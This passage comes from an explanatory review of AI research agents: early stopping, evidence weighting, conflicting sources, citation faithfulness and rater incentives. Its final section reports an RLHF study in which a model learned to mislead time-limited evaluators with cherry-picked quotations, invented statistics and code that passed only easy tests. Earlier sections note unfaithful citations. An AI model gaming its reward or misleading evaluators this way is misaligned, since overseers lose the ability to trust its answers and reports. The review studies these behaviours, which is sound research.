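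Agents also commit to leads of their own. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, traced failed searches to the first mistake the agent did not recover from. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures began while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a test of more general assistant tasks. One likely reason is that BrowseComp questions offer more plausible places to start. Across five runs of the same question, the similarity of the agent's queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third on BrowseComp, but stayed above 0.54 on GAIA.

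They then measured two habits in the BrowseComp runs. One was the share of queries that investigated a specific candidate, such as a named person, instead of general clues. The other was how often the agent changed direction:

switch rate = (number of stretches spent on one direction − 1) / number of queries

An agent that spends four queries on one person, three on another and three more on the first has switched twice in ten queries, a switch rate of 0.2. The most successful runs pursued specific candidates and switched often. Runs that pursued specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that switched often without specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because harder questions lead agents to search differently.

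Zhou and colleagues' remedy, HypoSearch, has a model list up to five hypotheses before committing to any. A separate search then investigates each one, and a final step compares the findings. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the answer the agent was most confident in reached 58.3%. The scores suggest the test had 60 questions, which would make the difference one question. Most of the gain seems to come from starting several searches independently, although HypoSearch needed about 29% fewer tool calls than five full runs. BrowseComp questions have a single right answer, and on a contested question the method would help with balance only if the hypotheses covered both sides.

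### Staying with a poor search

An agent whose search is failing could notice that the results are irrelevant and change its query. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, collected 245 sets of results that three annotators agreed were irrelevant, so the model should have searched again. They showed each model the same results either as the outcome of its own search or as reference material. GPT-4.1 chose to search again in 20.4% of cases when the results were presented as its own, and in 59.2% when they were presented as reference material. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 66.1% and 87.4%.

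Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose objectivity about their own actions. A simpler possible explanation is that models habitually open a page after a search. In 209 other cases, where a page was worth opening, GPT-4.1 opened one 97.6% of the time after its own search and 85.7% of the time otherwise, as we would expect if it had such a habit. Xiao and Yu kept the format the same and changed only whether the text attributed earlier work to the agent or to another assistant. They found no detectable effect on whether agents changed strategy.

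The content of the earlier work did matter in their tests. After ten steps down a dead end, seven models were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive strategy than after ten equally long neutral steps. For Qwen3-Next, the drop was 63.5 points.

### Stopping too soon

An agent can stop searching early when it finds what looks like a complete answer. *DRNoise* (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 100 questions by piecing together scattered records, such as certificates and delivery logs. When the researchers added one document to the collection that stated a wrong answer outright, the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete chain of records leading to the right answer fell from 45% to 16%. In one run with the false document, the agent stopped after two searches, although the records it had retrieved were compatible with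 both the right answer and the false one. Without that document, it had searched four times and answered correctly.

*DRNoise* includes a simple model of the risk. If refuting a claim takes m further steps, and the agent has a probability s of stopping before each one, it reaches the refutation with probability

(1 − s)^m.

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, its chance of completing four more steps is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Allowing more searches would not help, because the agent itself ends the search.

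Agents also stop searching early when nobody has planted a false document. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examined small open search agents on ordinary factual questions. In 63.1% of runs, the untrained base model answered without ever finding clear and sufficient evidence. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 35.3%, but the share of runs in which the agent had good evidence and still gave no answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%.

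*Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a system that, before each research step, sets out what would count as enough evidence. The wording of that condition matters a great deal when the question is contested. The favourable sleep study would satisfy "find a randomised trial" but not "find the largest trials, whatever their results".

A long search is often a sign that an agent is stuck, and searching for longer is a poor way to find missing evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on the same 830 questions. On questions where some agents succeeded and others failed, the successful ones made 14 fewer searches on average but found far more of the key evidence.

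### Estimating what the whole pool supports

If an agent's reading is a biased sample, an auditor might try to correct for the bias, as pollsters do when they give more weight to groups that rarely answer the phone. Xiao and colleagues developed one such correction, CESS, which starts from a candidate pool of N documents and gives each one an evidence score Y between −1 and 1. In their medical data, the score is the probability that a study reports a significant increase in some outcome minus the probability that it reports a significant decrease. A positive score can therefore indicate harm, for example if the outcome is headaches. In the debate data, a document scores 1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it undermines the claim, and an intermediate value if it does both.

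The target is the average score over the pool:

pool average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

The obvious estimate is the average over the documents the agent opened. The researchers test how much this estimate depends on the order of the results by ranking the same pool twice, once with supporting documents first and once with opposing documents first. Ranking sensitivity is the absolute difference between the two estimates.

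CESS begins with a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. The average of these predictions, M, is a first guess at the pool average. Each opened document then reveals how far its own prediction was off. CESS gives this error more weight if the agent was unlikely to select the document, or unlikely to have continued searching for that long:

raw estimate = M + (1/K) × sum over opened documents of (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

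Here m is the document's predicted score, p the probability of selecting it in that round, s the probability of reaching the round, and K the maximum number of rounds. If every document had the same chance of selection, p would be 1/N and no document would receive extra weight for being an unlikely choice.

A few heavily weighted documents can make the raw estimate swing wildly. CESS therefore moves it back towards the prediction, using a number λ between 0 and 1:

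final estimate = M + λ × (raw estimate − M)

It also keeps the result between −1 and 1.

### A pool of four documents

In an invented example, document A supports a claim and documents B, C and D oppose it, so the pool average is −0.5. The predictions have the right signs but are too close to zero, so they average −0.25.

| Document | Score | Predicted score | Chance of selection, supporting-first | Chance of selection, opposing-first |
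|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The agent searches for up to two rounds, with an 80% chance of reaching the second, and λ is 0.5. When supporting documents come first, it opens A and then B, which average 0. A contributes 0.5 / (4 × 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.18. B contributes −0.5 / (4 × 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ −1.56, which is much larger in magnitude because the agent was unlikely to open B.

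raw estimate = −0.25 + ½ × (0.18 − 1.56) = −0.94

final estimate = −0.25 + 0.5 × (−0.94 + 0.25) ≈ −0.60

When opposing documents come first, the agent opens B and then C, which average −1. The same calculation gives a final estimate of −0.48. Ranking sensitivity falls from 1 to about 0.1, and both estimates are close to the true value of −0.5.

Other runs would go less well. If the agent had stopped after opening A, the final estimate would be −0.21. That is much better than 1, the average over the one opened document, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the prediction. Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate equals the pool average in expectation, even if the predictions are poor, provided the probabilities are correct and the agent could have selected any document. This does not guarantee an accurate estimate in any single run.

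### How well the correction worked

The medical test used 200 questions and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searching for four rounds. The debate test used Open Deep Research running on Qwen2.5-32B. Its main results cover the first two documents the system selected. "Average error" is the typical distance from the pool average.

| Test | Estimate | Average error | Ranking sensitivity |
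|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Average over opened documents | 0.1743 | 0.2445 |
| Medical | Prediction alone | 0.2571 | 0 |
| Medical | Correction before shrinking | 0.1893 | 0.2626 |
| Medical | CESS | 0.1583 | 0.1481 |
| Debate | Average over opened documents | 0.5727 | 0.5849 |
| Debate | Prediction alone | 0.2404 | 0 |
| Debate | Correction before shrinking | 0.3053 | 0.1492 |
| Debate | CESS | 0.2287 | 0.0746 |

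The order of the documents clearly changed what the agents read. On the debate tasks, the average over opened documents moved by 0.5849, more than a quarter of the scale from −1 to 1. This is a stress test, since ordinary search engines don't sort pages by stance. The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. On another 200 medical questions, the average moved by only about 0.04.

The case for the correction itself is weaker. CESS cut ranking sensitivity by 87.2% on the debate tasks, but the prediction alone, which uses nothing the agent read, was almost as accurate and did not change with the ranking. On the medical questions, reading the documents did help, but the correction was slightly worse than plain averaging until the researchers shrank it towards the prediction.

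Shrinking any estimate towards a fixed number makes it steadier, so Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method at equal accuracy. CESS was less sensitive to ranking in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no detectable difference. When they matched the methods on sensitivity instead, CESS was less accurate in 10 comparisons and more accurate in three. In a longer debate test of up to ten rounds, they also tried a crude alternative that moved the average over opened documents three-quarters of the way towards the typical average on other questions. It had a smaller average error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310) but was more sensitive to ranking.

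### Why the corrected estimate hides the distortion

A corrected estimate doesn't show how much the search distorted what the agent read, because the correction is designed to remove that distortion. In the four-document example, the evidence the agent read averaged 0 in one run and −1 in the other, but the corrected estimates were −0.60 and −0.48. Someone who saw only the corrected estimates would conclude that ranking had little effect.

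Xiao and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose an estimator recovers the pool average in expectation under every way of searching. Then for any two ways of searching, the expected difference between its estimates is

pool average − pool average = 0,

however different the documents that the agent opened.

Measuring the distortion requires running the search with and without the agent's choices. The team did this in 4,800 runs on medical questions. They compared the agent's selection of documents with random selection, and they compared letting the agent decide when to stop, which it did after about five rounds on average, with always running ten rounds. The effect of selection on a given question was fairly repeatable across three runs (0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the effect of stopping was not (0.10), so differences between questions in the stopping effect were mostly noise.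 As the proof implies, differences between corrected estimates poorly predicted the measured effects of selection (correlations of 0.27 and 0.24).

### What an auditor would need

The correction requires a complete list of candidate documents, which nobody has for the open web. It also counts every document equally. An auditor could give better studies more weight, but would have to set the weights in advance. The tests used fairly small open models, which may search differently from current commercial agents.

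The selection probabilities are a bigger obstacle. Xiao and colleagues could record them because they had replaced the agent's search tool with one that gave every document some chance of selection. An ordinary search engine returns a fixed list, and an agent will almost never open a study at rank 500. When a share u of the pool is out of reach, CESS gives a range 2u wide instead of a single estimate. In a simulation where the search always made the same choices, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range then covers about 1.93 of the 2 points on the scale and gives almost no information. Commercial products don't publish selection probabilities, so an outside auditor could not apply the correction to their reports even with a complete list of the relevant studies.

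## What do models do with conflicting passages?

Models given passages on both sides of a question often answer from one side only, though they can usually recognise the disagreement when asked. A system can therefore find counter-evidence and still leave it out of the answer. Which side appears in the answer can depend on how closely a passage resembles the question, how often the passages repeat a point, and what the model learned in training.

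### Which of two passages wins

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied the simplest case, with one passage on each side. To build their dataset, ConflictingQA, they had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a link between aspartame and cancer, and searched Google for pages supporting each answer. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question. They then gave a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, told it to use only those texts, and allowed only a one-word answer.

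A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that passage's answer. Each passage faced at least five opponents, once in each order, so a passage with five opponents took part in ten contests. If the model gave that passage's answer in seven of them, the passage's win rate was 70%.

Wan and colleagues first looked for features of a passage that went with a high win rate. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. Similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question mattered for every model except GPT-4, for which they had only 38 passages to analyse.

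This correlation might arise because passages that match a question also tend to answer it more directly, so the researchers edited the "yes" passages and reran the contests. They tried ten changes and compared each with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Six changed style or detail, such as by adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, and these had little effect or lowered the win rate. The other four made the passage more relevant to the question and raised the win rate substantially. One of these four only added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, which contributed no evidence.

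People tend to find references and a neutral tone credible, so Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance. Some of the results support this less strongly than others. An early Claude model added the references without being given any sources, so it probably invented many of them, and models did no harm by ignoring them. Another edit added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, which tests clarity as much as relevance. The result for the opening line is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

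If newer models behave the same way, a passage that resembles the question has an advantage both in the search ranking and in the answer. A trial report in technical language might barely make it into the search results, and the model might then favor an advertisement that repeats the user's question. But this test used models from 2023 and required one-word answers, so the models had to choose a side.

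### Repetition, order and model size

A real search returns more than two passages, and some of them repeat each other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies this with a larger dataset, GroupQA. It pairs 1,635 contentious questions with 15,058 web documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between those supporting yes and those supporting no.

To test the effect of repetition, Naphade took 200 of the questions and gave four models up to ten documents that all contradicted their original answers. The documents were distinct in one condition and rewordings of a single document in the other.

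| Model | Changed its answer after distinct documents | Changed its answer after rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With one or two documents, distinct evidence changed Llama's answer more often than rewordings did, but rewordings overtook it as the number of documents grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. An earlier study, *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), also found that models became more receptive to evidence when the text restated it in different words.

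Ten rewordings of a trial report contain one trial's worth of evidence. In the twelve-trial example, mistaking three news stories about one favourable trial for three separate trials would give odds of 64 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

The table may overstate the effect of repetition. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, so the distinct documents may have run out while the rewordings continued to ten. The models that labelled the web documents also rated three-quarters of them as weak, and one "no" document on whether the diamond industry helps mining regions is a bibliography entry. Rewordings written by a language model may have been more persuasive only because they were clearer.

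The effect also weakened when the model started with one document on each side, which is closer to a real search that finds both sides. The models then changed their answers less often, and distinct documents influenced Llama more than rewordings did. In smaller models, rewordings still sometimes had more influence. Naphade suggests removing duplicates and deliberately retrieving documents that disagree.

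A model can also neglect a view because fewer documents support it. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested ambiguous questions, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, which differs between the basketball player and the professor. Systems did worse as the number of documents supporting each valid answer became more uneven. The team had a separate copy of the model read each document and then had the copies debate, which reduced the drop in performance but did not remove it. The questions involved ambiguous names rather than disputed evidence, but a model might similarly neglect one unfavourable trial among many favourable pages.

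Order had a smaller effect in GroupQA. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came before the one opposing it.

Naphade also reports that larger models respond less to documents. The evidence comes from ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The fitted curve is

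average shift in the probability of "yes" = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097.

This gives a shift of 0.18 for the smallest models and about 0.12 for the largest. After seeing all the documents for a question, DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer 17.1% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 12.1%. Larger models therefore seem somewhat harder to move. The gap seems much smaller than the tenfold difference between the shifts Naphade also gives for these two models (0.075 for DeepSeek and 0.0074 for Llama). Those shifts nearly match the changes in each model's average answer (0.078 and 0.007), in which shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out. Stability protects a correct answer from bad documents, but it can also lead a model to keep its answer after receiving good counter-evidence.

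### Correct and incorrect documents on health questions

ConflictingQA and GroupQA don't establish which answers are correct, so they can't show whether a model sided with the better evidence. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, tested this with 920 pairs of web documents that contradict each other on a health question. Experts had determined the correct answers from scientific evidence. One question was whether coffee can help people lose weight, and the correct answer was yes. One document described green coffee as useful for weight loss, while the other's answer was "Of course not!"

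Each model answered yes or no under five conditions. The two Meditron models are versions of the Llama and Qwen models above them with further training in medicine.

| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
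| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

A model that always answered "no" would score 73.5%, because "no" is correct for that share of the pairs. Three of the six models scored lower than this when given both documents, whichever came first, and would have done better without any documents.

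GPT-4o used the two documents well, but its accuracy fell by more than 13 percentage points when the incorrect one came first. Other models were less sensitive to order, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when the correct document came second, so no single order suits every model. Medical training helped Llama a great deal when the documents conflicted, but it had mixed effects on Qwen.

The prompt told the models to answer from the document they were given, so their low scores with only an incorrect document cannot be attributed to poor judgement alone. The 920 pairs also cover only 81 questions, so a model's error about one treatment could count many times.

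HealthContradict tests whether a model picks the right side when two documents disagree. Because the model answers only yes or no, the test can't show whether it would mention the disagreement to the reader.

### How often sources conflict, and whether answers report it

Even simple factual searches often return conflicting answers. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 questions that should have a single answer, such as when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out. Annotators found conflicting answers for about 25% of the questions, mostly different names, dates or places. They most often chose the answer that most results supported. This is sensible if the results are independent, but less so if some are copied from others.

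Conflict is more common when the question is contentious. Naphade searched separately for each side of 1,948 such questions and found at least one document on both sides for 1,635 of them (84%). Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user's search returns conflicting evidence, because one study excluded questions of opinion and the other sought out disputes.

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) examined whether models report conflicts between sources. They gathered 458 questions with about nine search results each, and trained annotators recorded whether the results disagreed and why. For 115 questions, the sources gave conflicting opinions or research findings, so an appropriate answer had to describe the debate and summarise the views neutrally.

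With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode did this only 36.2% of the time. Across all 458 questions, the search results supported about 96% of the same model's factual sentences, so poor citation support does not explain the failures. In a sample of failed answers the team read, those on conflicting opinions gave a single view or strongly favoured one. For example, when asked where the hot dog originated, one model described only the Chicago-style hot dog, citing a source for each sentence. It omitted the rival claims of Frankfurt and Vienna, which were in the search results.

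The model did much better with guidance. The share of appropriate answers rose to 73.3% when the model had to classify the disagreement before answering, and to 87.9% when the researchers told it the correct category. Naphade found that models detected a conflict between documents at least 89.8% of the time. Models therefore often leave out disagreements they can identify.

Asking the model to look for disagreement lowered the share of appropriate answers from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions where the sources agreed. A language model scored the answers, and its scores matched human scores on 89 of 100 examples. Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

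In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to assess each document and name the type of conflict before answering. The models became much better at declining to answer when the documents were insufficient, and at supporting their claims when they did answer. Neither result directly shows that the models reported more opposing evidence.

### Answer first, quotation second

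A citation seems to tell the reader where a claim came from, but some systems settle on the claim before they choose the citation. GopherCite wrote its answer first and its quotation second. Menick and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The first term is the probability of writing a particular answer, and the second is the probability of selecting a particular quotation given that answer. Both terms depend on the documents, so the answer could still come from the page the model was reading. But the model selects the quotation to fit an answer it has already written.

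Suppose the page about the sleep supplement reports a benefit that vanished by week eight. If the model first writes "Yes, it helps people fall asleep", only the sentence about the benefit fits that answer. Choosing the quotation first might have led to a more careful answer, but a model that chose the favourable sentence could still have written the same one. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the reason for the claim.

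Other systems write the whole answer from what the model learned in training, then search for documents to support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) points out that citations added this way cannot show how the model arrived at its answer. Searching for supporting documents is also a poor way to find out that the answer is wrong.

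### Do cited documents influence the answer?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the claim. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page that says so without having used it.

They tested Command-R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents with citations:

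1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two of them.
2. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a document that did not support the claim, such as a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document among the passages.
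4. If the new answer contained the same words, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for them.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated search. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in one condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The genuine sources were usually still among the passages, so the answer may well have come from them. The experiment shows that the model sometimes cited a document because it contained matching words. A follow-up test supports this reading, since it suggests that most of the altered documents probably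 did not contain the claim. Given only the altered document, the model reproduced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had documents it had originally cited. The study covered one model and one set of questions.

Removing a document and asking the question again is a more direct test of influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence this way, and notes that a source has no measurable influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. For the same reason, if two pages report the same trial, removing just one may change nothing even though the model used both.

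In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer passed its citation check perfectly. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, they found that one of the cited documents had little influence on the answer. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single case, and some of those changes may have been minor, but it shows that an answer's citations can poorly reflect which documents influenced it.

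Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing, given about nine documents per question.

### Pages visited but not cited

AI search products often retrieve more pages than they cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,929 answers that 11 search models gave to real users in March and April 2025. It defined the attribution gap as the number of relevant pages visited minus the number cited. The table gives the median for each measure.

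| Model family | Pages visited | Pages cited | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The low figure for GPT-4o may be misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs mostly listed pages that the answers cited, partly because 7% of the citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. Gemini cited no pages in 92% of its answers.

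They wanted to know whether AI companies give publishers proper credit, so they did not record whether the uncited pages disagreed with the answers. They also counted every page in a log as relevant and visited, but a model can receive a search result without opening it, as the PayPal example showed. Even a page the model read may have gone uncited because it was off topic, unreliable, or a copy of a page the answer cited.

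A small gap doesn't rule out cherry-picking either, because an answer can cite every page it used and still leave out the unfavourable evidence from each.

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten pages about the sleep supplement and cites five favourable ones. The attribution gap is five, whatever the other five pages contain. The reader has lost nothing if those pages are copies of the favourable trial report, but the answer is badly cherry-picked if they are the four trials that found no difference and a careful review of all five trials.

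## Do human ratings reward one-sided evidence?

Human ratings can reward one-sided evidence, because raters usually judge an answer by the references it shows and don't look for the ones it leaves out. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind warned of this when they introduced their early systems that cite sources, but there is little direct evidence that it happens. The main experiment on whether training on human ratings makes wrong answers more persuasive includes only a few examples of cherry-picking, and later critics found serious problems with its set-up.

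The argument has five steps:

1. A rater compares two answers to a question, each with its own references.
2. The rater checks whether the references support the answer but does not search for other evidence.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rater's choices from the same material.
4. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the system or to choose among its answers.
5. The system comes to favour references that raters find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

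The score is a function r(question, answer, references), so studies that the answer omits don't affect it. An answer that cites three favourable drug trials gets the same score whether three or thirty trials exist. In the earlier example, that difference lowered the probability that the drug works from 98.5% to 51%.

This shows only that training does not penalize the omission. Training would encourage it only if raters also preferred the one-sided answer, perhaps because it is shorter or sounds more certain. They might not, since some raters will know the subject and others may like an answer that describes the evidence as mixed.

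Selection can greatly magnify whatever preference the raters have. Suppose 5% of the answers a model writes about the sleep supplement mention only the favourable trial, and the reward model scores these above all the others. If the system writes n answers and returns the best-scoring one, the chance that it returns a one-sided answer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being one-sided, the chance of getting at least one one-sided answer would be 19% with 4 candidates, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64, the numbers used for the small, medium and large WebGPT models. If the reward model scored fuller answers higher, the system would return a one-sided answer only when every candidate was one-sided. With four candidates, that would happen once in 160,000 questions.

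### WebGPT's raters and the first warning

The 2021 WebGPT paper seems to be the first to make this argument about a system that cites web pages. In Nakano and colleagues' careful rating procedure, a rater read one of two answers with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was. The rater then did the same for the other answer, compared the two on several qualities, and gave an overall verdict.

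Raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not have to do their own research, which would have been difficult and expensive. Each comparison already took about ten minutes, or roughly 3,600 hours for the 21,500 that Nakano and colleagues collected. Even with this narrower task, two raters agreed on only 73% of comparisons, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

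Raters were instructed to give the most weight in their overall verdict to unsupported information, then to whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then to any additional helpful information. A rater could therefore reward an answer for mentioning the four unfavourable sleep trials, as helpful extra information. But a rater who had never heard of those trials would have no reason to mark down an answer that left them out.

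Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on raters' overall verdicts, not directly on the other details they recorded, and merged "much better" with "better". For most of the project, raters could skip the rest of the form in nine comparisons out of ten. The researchers also tried training the model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

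The raters' verdicts strongly affected the system. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresented the evidence. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. As a possible remedy, they suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

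The WebGPT paper also reports "early signs" of the problem, because WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. This is weak evidence that the ratings were responsible. A slanted question can bias the search results, and the underlying GPT-3 model may have accepted such assumptions before anyone rated its answers. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the same model's answers to slanted questions with and without selection by the reward model.

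### GopherCite and the study nobody could replicate

Raters for DeepMind's GopherCite had to make a stricter judgement, marking an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed any further information to be convinced. A sceptical rater could have rejected the sleep answer because they wanted to know whether anyone had run other trials, while a less sceptical one could reasonably have accepted a quotation from a randomised trial.

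Menick and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. The model learned to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether raters would find an answer both plausible and supported by its quotations. On questions that called for an explanation, raters judged that 46% of answers met both standards when the system generated a single answer, and 67% did when the reward model chose the best of 16.

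Quotations that satisfy a rater can still be misleading. Menick and colleagues gave the example of an answer that cites a study that several others have failed to replicate. The study exists and the quotation supports the answer, so a rater who doesn't know about the failed replications may well be convinced. Menick and colleagues suggested adding a model that searches for evidence against the answer.

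They also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible. In a separate assessment, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, alongside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. These raters judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. So at least 37% of the answers (59.3 − 22.2) were rated supported and plausible but not both truthful and informative.

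Many of the failures behind this gap came from evidence that was fictional, metaphorical or satirical, so the gap does not measure cherry-picking. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters needed only common sense to see that these answers were literally false, and some raters' comments suggest that they did.

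Having to quote a source may have made such errors more likely. Few people write that Red Bull does not make you grow wings, so a model that has to quote something will find the slogan much more easily. The model did better when someone had written a rebuttal. It correctly answered that people use all of their brain, quoting an article that debunked the claim that we use only 10%. Answers about obscure health products could have a similar problem if nobody has published a criticism of them.

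WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, where raters judged 54% of its best model's answers both true and informative. Its instructions called for trustworthy sources, while GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. This may explain part of the difference, but the teams also tested their systems differently. WebGPT still made similar mistakes, including the claim that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

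### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above. Their main task used long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a question and two possible answers. One was correct, and the other was the wrong answer that had tempted the most people. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

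The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate human arguments, then trained it further with one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments about passages, and the other on general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to test the results, and paid them twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one. The readers had the passage, the question, both possible answers and the model's argument, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people can't read 5,000 tokens carefully in that time. The researchers also ran a programming version, in which evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. For that task, the model was rewarded if its program passed two easy tests.

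| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' errors, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training increased overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. With the reward based on similar arguments, readers were wrong more than half the time. This doesn't seem to be because evaluators made less effort. Readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

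Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused much of the effect. However, the correctness reward did not reward good explanations, and readers often found the explanations unconvincing and answered "unsure", so weaker writing may explain some of the difference.

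The study's evidence about cherry-picking consists of individual examples. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The model gave the wrong answer, an alien race, both before and after training, and picked out pieces of the story to support it. A reader noticed that the quotations in the earlier version didn't rule out robots. A reader of the later version wrote that the argument provided "the evidence needed".

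In this example, the model cherry-picked both before and after the training, but did so more skillfully afterward. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with invented evidence. Some of what the model made up before the training was nonsensical or irrelevant, while its later inventions included convincing statistics. They did not count how often the model cherry-picked before or after the training, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% reflects every way an argument can persuade, including invented facts, consistent reasoning and subtle logical errors.

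### What the critics found

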